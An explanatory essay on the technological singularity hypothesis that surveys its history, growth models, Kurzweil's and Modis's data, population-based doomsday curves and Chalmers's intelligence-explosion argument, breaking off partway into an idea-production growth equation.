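# The Singularity Hypothesis and the Doubts About Lasting Technological Progress and the Limits of Information Technology

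## What the singularity hypothesis claims

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technological progress speeds up further progress and will accelerate until it changes human life abruptly and in ways nobody can foresee. Most of its defenders expect this change to come from machines that design better machines. Among its critics, some economists think progress is slowing, some engineers expect computing to run into limits, and some historians regard the computer as a late product of the industrial revolution. The dispute is hard to follow partly because writers have used "singularity" to mean different things since the 1950s, and evidence against one of them may not apply to another.

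### The history of the word

In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to human history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, a pioneer of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the acceleration of technology, in which progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Later writers have relied heavily on this remark, though it is a single sentence in a long memoir. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in it, and he leaves it unclear which of the two men chose the word. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his first draft of the memoir as "written in haste" to meet a deadline.

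The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that most people now associate with the word "singularity". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

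Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied von Neumann's word "singularity" to the mechanism Good had described. In *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005), he dates his first use of the word to a magazine column of January 1983, but the essay that spread it was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). There he observed that von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would only get more technical riches than it could absorb. He thought such intelligence could come from computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. Good had thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised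 if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) defined the singularity as a "future period", rather than a point in time, in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011) summarises his case as resting on the exponential and predictable development of information technology. The emphasis had thus shifted from progress in general to superhuman minds, and then partly back to progress in general.

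### Three claims under one name

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2010), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term in the literature. He sorted the main ones into three groups, much the same as those the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already described. The acceleration claim is that technology as a whole speeds up because each generation of tools helps people make the next. The explosion claim, which is Good's, is that once machines can improve machines, their intelligence rises at an accelerating rate. The horizon claim is that nobody living before a certain point can predict what comes after it.

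Yudkowsky (2007) argued that the modest forms of these claims support one another, but the strong forms contradict one another. Suppose someone extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The strong horizon claim rules out forecasts of that kind, and the strong explosion claim implies that machine designers would have broken the trend by working much faster than human ones.

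Each claim can also be true on its own. Technology could accelerate for centuries with humans doing all the inventing, which is how Vinge read von Neumann. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that the world was now in the singularity, but he described a continuous exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description matches the acceleration claim, which does not require a runaway.

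An intelligence explosion does not need a long history of acceleration. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who proposed that the explosion follows if people build the first capable AI by an "extendible method", one that they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. This condition does not depend on the pace of progress in medicine or transport. Machines could even overtake people without any acceleration. In a simple model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises at a constant rate. Machines eventually pass people, which comes as a surprise only because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own.

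The horizon claim is the easiest to separate from the others, because forecasts can fail without any superhuman mind. Sandberg reports a model by Hamacher in which each period's price sets the quantity that producers supply in the next. For some supply and demand curves, the market becomes chaotic, and small errors in the starting figures grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless. The strong horizon claim also probably overstates how unpredictable a superhuman mind would be. A weak player could predict that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would win, even if, as the claim's defenders argue, predicting its moves would require playing as well as it did. Vinge later made a weaker claim in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), where he called what lies beyond the transition "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before and added that nothing need become infinite there.

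Amnon Eden, who edited a large collection of essays on the subject, objects to this kind of separation in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). He maintains that every careful account combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That may accurately describe what authors write, but it does not follow that the three must be accepted or rejected together. Eden himself cites a counterexample, the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because, on a cosmic scale, the next step need not matter more than earlier ones did.

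The separation matters most when weighing evidence. Historical growth figures can count for or against the acceleration claim, but Sandberg doubts they can do much to support or refute the other two, which concern a process that may not have started when the figures were collected.

### Three growth laws

Much of the argument depends on the shape of a technology's growth curve. Let X be the technology's level at time t, X₀ its initial level, and g its initial growth rate.

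Exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate for ever, so that each doubling takes equally long:

X(t) = X₀ · e^(gt)

In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises in proportion to the level already reached:

X(t) = X₀ / (1 − gt)

The bottom of that fraction shrinks to zero at t = 1/g, and there the formula reaches infinity. Logistic growth, the S-curve, has a ceiling K:

X(t) = K / (1 + (K/X₀ − 1) · e^(−rt)), with r = g / (1 − X₀/K)

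The condition on r makes the logistic curve start at the same growth rate as the other two. In the table, all three curves start at a value of 1 and a growth rate of 2 per cent a year, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 10.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
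| 40 | 2.23 | 5.00 | 2.13 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 50.00 | 2.48 |
| 50 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.52 |
| 100 | 7.39 | none | 5.06 |
| 200 | 54.60 | none | 9.04 |

For the first ten years, ordinary measurement error would hide the differences. The hyperbolic curve then rises faster than the others, with most of its growth in its last few years. Someone in year 25 with noisy data could not tell the logistic curve from the exponential. After half a century the logistic curve is only about 7 per cent lower, and it does not pass its midpoint until about year 99, but by year 200 the exponential is six times higher.

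An exponential curve has the same percentage growth everywhere, so it has no "knee" where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. The apparent bend moves when the vertical axis is rescaled. This casts doubt on a popular version of the singularity argument, in which Kurzweil places the present near the knee.

The economist Ihor Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, models how a technology could move from exponential to hyperbolic growth. At first, human engineers of fixed ability I improve machines of ability A, so A grows exponentially, at the rate kIA, where k is a constant. If the machines then replace the engineers, A takes the place of I, the rate becomes kA², and growth turns hyperbolic. Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance and assumes that it doubles every eighteen months and that people start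 out a hundred times more able than machines. On these assumptions, machines match people in about ten years, and A reaches infinity roughly two years later. He offers the figures as an illustration, and they can be no more than that, because processor speed is a poor measure of skill at design and the result depends on how fast improvement responds to intelligence. If the proportional growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A never reaches infinity.

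In the general form, which Sandberg takes from growth theory, knowledge (X) grows at the rate gX^φ. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. When φ equals 1, growth is exponential. When φ is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate keeps falling. When φ is even slightly above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, though that date can be remote. From a starting rate of 2 per cent a year, it is year 50 if φ = 2 and year 500 if φ = 1.1. Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted world population growth well, until population fell below the curve after 1970.

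### Measuring progress

X has to be something that people can measure. Moore's law, one of several measures used in the debate, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is exponential growth of about 41 per cent a year, or about a thousandfold in twenty years. It describes what manufacturers have achieved and is not a law of nature. It also concerns components, and doubling the transistors on a chip does not make a programmer, let alone an economy, twice as productive.

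Economists look at output instead. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, can rise because workers have better methods or simply because they have more equipment. Total factor productivity is meant to isolate the effect of better methods. Its growth is the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, hours worked by 1 per cent and the capital stock by 4 per cent, and capital earns a third of all income. Labour productivity then grows by 2 per cent. The extra capital accounts for 1.33 percentage points of output growth (a third of 4) and the extra hours for 0.67 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1 percentage point is growth in total factor productivity. Economists use this remainder to measure technical progress, although it also includes any errors in the other figures.

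A general-purpose technology is one that most industries use and that prompts further inventions in them, as steam and electricity did. Few people would deny that computers qualify. The second question in the debate is whether information technology belongs to the late industrial revolution or begins a new era. If it belongs to the old one, computers extend the work of the factory, the railway and the telephone, and their benefits should spread slowly, peak and fade as those of electricity did. If it begins a new one, the industrial past is a poor guide to what comes next. The answer does not settle the singularity hypothesis, because progress could be slow in a new era or speed up sharply at the end of the old one.

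### What a sceptic has to show

The strong version of the hypothesis is that growth has no bound, or that it reaches infinity at a finite date. (Kendiukhov uses "strong" for the finite date alone and "weak" for machines that merely exceed human intelligence.) A single limit on growth, however distant, would refute it. Physics sets such a limit on material growth, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space within reach therefore grows only with the cube of time, and exponential growth cannot continue for ever on resources that grow that slowly. Information is also limited. By one physical bound that Sandberg cites, a system of one kilogram and one metre can hold at most about 10⁴³ bits. Knowledge or culture might conceivably go on improving in value within such limits, but knowledge cannot become infinite at a finite date, and Sandberg finds few if any writers who think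 otherwise.

Defenders reply that the hypothesis does not depend on growth actually becoming infinite. The equations of gravity also contain singularities, and physicists take them to mark where the theory stops applying. An infinity in a growth formula may likewise be a sign that some great change of regime will happen before growth reaches that point. This reply is fair, but it gives up the strong version of the hypothesis for the weak one, which is that the world faces a burst of change as large as industrialisation, but faster.

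The economist Robin Hanson fitted a growth model to estimates of world output. In that fit, as Sandberg reports it, output doubled every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. In Hanson's separate model of an economy with machine intelligence, output doubles in months.

A distant limit to growth does not refute the hypothesis. In the table, a ceiling of 10 stops the logistic curve after a tenfold gain, but a ceiling of a million would leave room for an unprecedented transformation before growth levelled off. The sceptic has to show that the limit is close, or that gains in technology will reach the rest of life too slowly to count as a burst. Research might become harder faster than machines can add to the supply of researchers, chips might stop getting cheaper, or cheap computing might stay confined to a few industries while the rest of the economy is held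 back by tasks that no computer can do. Vinge proposed his own test in 1993. If the singularity was not going to happen, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work that further progress required.

Decades of slow growth in output per hour during a computer boom would count directly against the acceleration claim. They would be much weaker evidence against the explosion claim, because for most of that time no machine could do the work of researchers.

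## The case from the long record of accelerating change

The historical argument for the singularity hypothesis is that change has been accelerating as far back as anyone can date it, so people who expect the acceleration to stop should explain why. Defenders of the argument cite the price of computing, lists of major events since the origin of life, and long-run figures for population and output. These records differ a good deal in quality.

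### Kurzweil's law

Kurzweil gave the argument its best-known form in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He starts from a feedback loop in which each generation of tools helps people make the next. He thinks biological evolution worked the same way, with DNA and later the brain speeding up the steps that followed, so progress should be at least exponential. In a second loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful, and the growth rate itself rises.

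Kurzweil argues that each technological method, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, levelling off once engineers have exhausted its potential. A new method then takes over and follows its own S-curve. The envelope of these curves, a line drawn across their tops, can keep rising exponentially even though each curve flattens. His main example is computing, where he counts five methods since the 1890s: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, with three-dimensional circuits as the likely successor.

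This makes the law hard to refute with a logistic curve, since Kurzweil already concedes that each technology follows one. But he then has to explain why a successor should always turn up. He answers that innovation draws on two nearly unlimited resources: the growing power of the tools themselves, and the variety that human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying. That is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't establish a law. Four handovers within one industry are a small sample, and computing is famous because its handovers happened. Transport also had a run of successors, up to the jet. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) observes that the speed of the fastest way to travel has hardly changed in the seventy years since.

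Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) has a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, which derives the law from a few equations. Let V be the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂W

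This gives ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people devote to computing, and assumes that N grows exponentially too, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to N times V:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

The percentage growth rate of W now rises exponentially instead of staying constant, and Kurzweil calls the result double exponential growth. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but is finite at every date, so his law has no mathematical singularity. The appendix also considers hyperbolic laws such as dW/dt = W², which do reach infinity, but Kurzweil sets them aside because he too doubts that knowledge can become infinite. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes "singularity" as a metaphor for a change too radical for people to understand at their present level of intelligence.

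The derivation depends heavily on its first step, in which Kurzweil assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level. This sets the exponent φ of growth theory at exactly 1. He considers this conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But if discoveries get harder to make and φ is a little below 1, even exponentially rising spending yields only ordinary exponential growth in the long run, at the rate c₄/(1 − φ), and the second level of acceleration disappears. The growth of N is also an assumption, and it cannot hold once computing takes up a large share of the economy.

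### Computing per dollar

For evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed that $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, the points curved upwards. His own figures for the doubling time are these, with the last row from the 2024 book:

| Period | Time for computing per dollar to double |
|---|---|
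| 1910–1950 | 3 years |
| 1950–1966 | 2 years |
| around 2000 | 1 year |
| 2005–2023 | about 16 months |

Other researchers broadly confirm the earlier rows. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, cited by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, found that instructions per second per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years, or doubled about every 20 months. For the kind of arithmetic used in science, the doubling took about 28 months. They also found a slowdown in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by a surge in which computing power per dollar doubled in little more than a year. The economist William Nordhaus, reviewing studies of computer prices adjusted for quality, reports annual falls of 15 to 30 per cent in the early studies and 25 to 45 per cent in the more recent ones. Progress therefore accelerated somewhat, but less smoothly than a single curve suggests.

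The last row is a problem for the law, because if the growth rate were itself growing, doubling times after 2005 should have dropped below a year. The 2005 appendix forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Kurzweil's estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. In the 2024 book he writes that a dollar, after inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the singularity is on schedule for 2045. Yet eighteen yearly doublings would have multiplied it by about 262,000. Letters from Prometheus uses Kurzweil's own data to put the shortfall in 2023 at two orders of magnitude. In a 2024 talk transcribed in The Singju Post, he cites 130 billion calculations per second per dollar for a Google machine, about 1/77 of the forecast, and half a trillion for a newer Nvidia chip, which is still only 1/20.

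The delay is only about eight years at first, but it grows. At one doubling every sixteen months, starting from the Google machine, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of all human brains in about 2076, rather than the 2049 projected in the appendix.

The plain exponential has done much better than the claim that the growth rate keeps rising, which has so far failed. Kurzweil told Science Friday that at the starting point in 1939, a dollar bought 0.000007 calculations per second. The Google machine provides about nineteen quadrillion times as much per dollar, which works out to one doubling every nineteen months for 84 years. Few trends in economic history have lasted so long at such a rate.

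The date of 2045 also depends partly on Kurzweil's judgment. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs it as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt society. Kurzweil chose the year whose new computers would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined. Letters from Prometheus notes that he gives no reason for preferring a billion to a million or a trillion. Machine intelligence may also arrive earlier or later than the hardware trend implies. Kurzweil himself credits better algorithms and more data with bringing AI breakthroughs earlier than experts expected.

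### Twenty-eight milestones

To show that change is accelerating in general, and not only in computing, Kurzweil plots major events of natural and human history in *The Singularity Is Near*. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from about two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

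Kurzweil knew that readers would suspect him of choosing events to fit his trend line, so he combined fifteen lists, including those from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined events were more scattered, but they still followed a straight line.

Agreement among lists is weaker support than it seems, because a shared habit of listing more events from the recent past will produce the same line. People remember the recent past in more detail, and more of its records survive. If a compiler keeps one event for each power of ten (a billion years ago, a hundred million, ten million and so on), the gap between each event and the next is always nine tenths of the earlier event's age, which gives a straight line on Kurzweil's plot. The events crowd together just before the compiler's own time, so a compiler in 1700 with the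 same habit would have found change accelerating towards a climax in 1700. The plot's axes add to the effect, because the gap between a past event and the next one on the list can't be longer than the earlier event's age.

Quirks of memory cannot explain the whole pattern, because the evidence that life stayed microscopic for most of its history comes from fossils. They are the biggest problem for the last few thousand years, where the argument requires the most precision.

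The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis supplied the consolidated version of the lists that Kurzweil printed, but he drew the opposite conclusion to Kurzweil's. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) returns to the analysis after twenty years. In the original analysis, Modis merged the events on thirteen lists into 28 clusters, which he calls canonical milestones. The first is the Big Bang, the 25th is the industrial revolution, and the 28th is the arrival of the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which his list dates to 1995.

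To turn dates into a quantity, Modis assumed that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it brings multiplied by the length of the quiet period after it. Since all 28 are events of the highest rank, he treated them as equally important. The complexity of a milestone is then simply 1 divided by the number of years until the next one. He added up these values, plotted them against the milestone's number instead of the calendar year, and fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve. Each curve implies dates for the milestones still to come:

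| Milestone | Logistic forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

If change had followed the exponential trend, there would have been five milestones by 2021, but Modis counts none. He writes that there have been many smaller ones, but nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concludes that the pace of change is now at its peak and will soon decline.

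His exponential is a hyperbola in calendar time. Each gap in the last column is a little under half the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite total. If the curve continued beyond the table, infinitely many milestones would have occurred before about 2022. Kurzweil never endorsed a hyperbola. His own rule is that the time between great shifts halves every decade, but it has a similar problem. If the personal computer and the Web were fourteen years apart, inventions of their rank should by now arrive every year or two, and it would be hard to name that many.

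The best reply to Modis is that he alone judged that nothing since 1995 qualifies as a milestone, whereas outside compilers supplied the original 28. A defender of acceleration could propose gene editing, the smartphone or the language models that now write much of the world's software, and his method has no rule for excluding them. Importance also takes time to show, so a compiler in 1995 might well have left out the internet.

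Another difficulty is how Modis groups events. His milestone 27 combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik. A method that merges two decades of upheaval into one milestone could not have produced five between 2009 and 2021, whatever happened in those years. Modis suggests that achievements in AI, robotics and bioengineering might together form a single milestone around 2033.

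The older part of the record doesn't favour his logistic curve by much either, since by his own account it and the exponential fit about equally well except at the last point. The comparison therefore depends on the gaps between the most recent milestones, which are 123 years, then 50, then 45. On his exponential curve, the final gap would be about 29 years. Moving one date by a decade or two would change the comparison, and each date is an average over a cluster.

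Modis also makes a theoretical argument, but the analogy behind it gives him little support. Cream stirred into coffee is a simple mixture at the start, intricate halfway through and simple again at the end, and he expects complexity in the human world to rise and fall the same way. The coffee is a closed system, though, while the Earth receives energy from the Sun, and Modis acknowledges that the world of his milestones is an open system. His count of zero is some evidence against a runaway already under way, but a fair test would need new lists from people with no stake in the answer.

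### The infinity of November 2026

World population once gave the acceleration argument its most impressive numbers, and counting people requires no judgement about what matters. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two of his students published *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot) in the journal *Science*, with a formula for world population that would reach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

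They began with the usual law of population growth, in which each person adds the same number of descendants on average:

dN/dt = aN

Here N is the number of people and a is a constant, so growth is exponential. The authors argued that humans differ from other species because they can communicate and cooperate. More people would then mean a higher growth rate. As the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, restates it, the law becomes

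dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

The authors fitted this to 24 published estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958, and k came out very close to 1. With k = 1 the equation has a simple solution:

N(t) = 1 / (a(t₀ − t))

This is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at t₀. In such a law, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The fitted version was

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

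and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is the middle of November. Comparing the formula at mid-year with United Nations estimates gives the following, in billions of people:

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades, the world's population stayed above the curve given by von Foerster's formula, which rises to infinity in 2026. The formula did better than many professional projections in the 1970s and 1980s, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, listed on the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population fell below the curve in about 1994. The predicted date has now passed with a little over eight billion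 people alive, as UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) reports.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) noted that von Foerster used the equation to make a point and did not believe that people would fill the universe. The exact date was also uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online tutorial, finds that a curve with a slightly different exponent, which reaches infinity around 2100, also fits the old data reasonably well.

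The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before total population did. The formula implies an annual rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or about 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.8 per cent in 2000. Actual growth peaked in the 1960s at slightly more than 2 per cent a year and has since fallen below 1 per cent. Because growth at its peak exceeded the formula's rate, population moved ahead of the prediction and did not fall behind it until the 1990s. For some thirty years, anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the prediction was coming true, although growth had stopped accelerating. Other growth curves, including those for computing, could mislead in the same way.

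Population growth fell off the hyperbola because families became smaller, not because food or space ran out. Medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had raised population by keeping more children alive. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that once more children survived, parents had fewer of them, helped by contraception and the move to cities. The birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960, and the United Nations expects population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

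### From people to ideas

Von Foerster offered only a loose explanation for his curve. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Once one person has had an idea, everyone can use it, so if each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. Kremer also assumed that, for most of history, better technology produced more food, which supported more people and kept income close to subsistence. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's law with k = 1.

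Kremer checked this against population estimates reaching back a million years and found that larger populations had generally grown faster, until recent decades. He also used a natural experiment that began about 12,000 years ago, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa, and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead. When European sailors reconnected the regions after 1500, population density and technology roughly followed their order of size, from Eurasia and Africa down to Tasmania. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. However, five regions make a small sample, and geography could also explain the pattern, since Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming.

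The model explains the break of the 1960s better than a fitted curve can. Kremer allowed for families to have fewer children once incomes rise well above subsistence. Better technology then no longer increases the population, though people may still develop new technology. The essayist Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, described the result as a singularity cancelled by the fall in population growth. Machinery made up for some of the missing people, but turning wealth into researchers became slower. He suggested that AI might restart the feedback loop by making it possible to buy researchers directly.

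If ideas depend on resources in general, the long record of output may be a better guide than population. In 2020 David Roodman, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic growth model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. His model, described in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, included random shocks, so one lucky or unlucky century could change the path of output afterwards. It therefore produced a range of dates for infinite output, where earlier fits gave only one. Half of its simulated futures reached infinite output by 2047.

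Roodman took this as a sign that the system is unstable, not as a forecast of infinite wealth. In versions of the model that include natural resources that growth can deplete, the economy may collapse instead. Recent decades also fit the hyperbola badly. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s but has grown by closer to 3 per cent since 1980, when growth should have sped up according to the model. Economists such as Robert Gordon have based a separate argument on this slowdown, which has now lasted nearly half a century. The model can attribute it to random shocks, but a model that allows so long a departure makes only loose predictions.

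In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also from 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that estimates of ancient population are too unreliable to show a smooth acceleration. Published figures for 10,000 BC range from about one million people to ten million. If the population at the time of Christ was 200 million, the average growth rate over the intervening ten thousand years was 0.05 per cent a year with the low figure and 0.03 per cent with the high one. Uncertainty of that size could create or hide the trend that Kremer's test is meant to detect. Estimates of ancient output are even less reliable, because they are largely these population figures multiplied by an assumed income close to subsistence.

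Garfinkel accepted that growth sped up enormously between about 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century. But he argued that a single transition, the industrial revolution and the changes leading up to it, would explain this just as well as a law operating since the Stone Age would. Hanson offers another reading of the same figures, as a sequence of growth modes in which long stretches of steady growth alternate with sudden jumps.

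Defenders of the hyperbola can answer that unreliable data do not count against it either, and that Kremer's mechanism gives an independent reason to expect acceleration wherever more output leads to more inventors. That is a fair answer, but the case then rests on the mechanism rather than the historical curve. The two readings also have different implications for the coming decades. If one hyperbolic law has held throughout, the steady growth since the 1970s is a lull that should end, whereas if history moves in steps, that growth is the normal pace of an industrial economy and will last until something sets off another step.

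## The case from machines that improve themselves

The argument that machines able to design machines would set off an intelligence explosion does not depend on the long historical record, including the curves that von Foerster and Kremer studied.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at everything, including designing machines. Since people designed this one, it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. He wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

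Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. He gave no reason to expect each machine to improve on its maker by as much as the one before did, or each design to take no longer than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of growth models to show that an explosion need not follow even when machines can do all the research. New ideas may become too hard to find, or some scarce input may hold up the whole process.

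Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
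2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers claims much less than people who expect an explosion lasting weeks. He also qualifies every premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. A successful worldwide ban on AI research would therefore not prove him wrong. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was that people or machines would not want to continue.

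Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He defines intelligence here by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether the machine would be conscious.

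The extension premise depends on the extendible, or easily improved, methods mentioned earlier. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but offers no obvious way to exceed it, and a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks a learning algorithm would be different because people could keep improving it and train it for longer. For the amplification premise, he applies Good's reasoning repeatedly. If each system can design another that exceeds its intelligence by at least a fixed ratio, enough repetitions will reach any level of intelligence.

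The argument does not require technology to have been accelerating. Technology could have stood still for ten thousand years before the first AI+, and the repetition would still begin with that machine. Chalmers distrusted forecasts from hardware trends because he thought the main obstacle to AI was software that nobody had yet found. He did rely a little on recent history for his timing, since he expected AI to go out of date as quickly as other computer products. But because the argument does not depend on a trend, no trend can support it either, so the amplification premise needs a separate justification.

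A related argument does need a trend in computing speed. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Yudkowsky in 1996, supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work. If the designers are programs running on the latest computers, the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as separate from an intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. To illustrate the difference, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) adapts an example from Vinge in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, writing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

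### The proportionality premise

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings at least an equal gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could design. Then, for any two systems a and b with G(a) greater than G(b),

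G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

People must also be able to start the process by designing something more intelligent than themselves. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and can design a machine with an intelligence of 110. That machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its makers, so it can design a machine at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best one they can design. This second machine has an intelligence of at least 121, and the third has at least 133. At 10 per cent a generation, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations.

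If a hundredfold gain is enough for AI++, the premise has to hold only for those 49 generations, in one line of machines.

The result depends on how people measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines would gain equal amounts each generation instead of equal percentages, and the proportionality thesis would fail. Chalmers admits this and limits the thesis to measures that agree with ordinary judgements of who is cleverer than whom. He also offers a version that replaces intelligence with any ability, such as programming, as long as systems that have more of it can build systems with proportionately more. But then the ability that explodes may not be one that anyone else cares about. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI systems could improve rapidly at the narrow tasks of AI research while their usefulness in the wider economy improved much more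 slowly.

The thesis also leaves out how long each machine takes to design its successor. If each machine designed a successor 10 per cent better than itself but took twice as long as its own designer had, intelligence would still grow without limit, but too slowly to be called an explosion.

### A growth model with machine researchers

Yudkowsky later treated Good's claim as a question about the growth that comes from reinvesting intelligence in its own improvement. Economists already had an equation for questions of this kind, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

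dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^(1−β)

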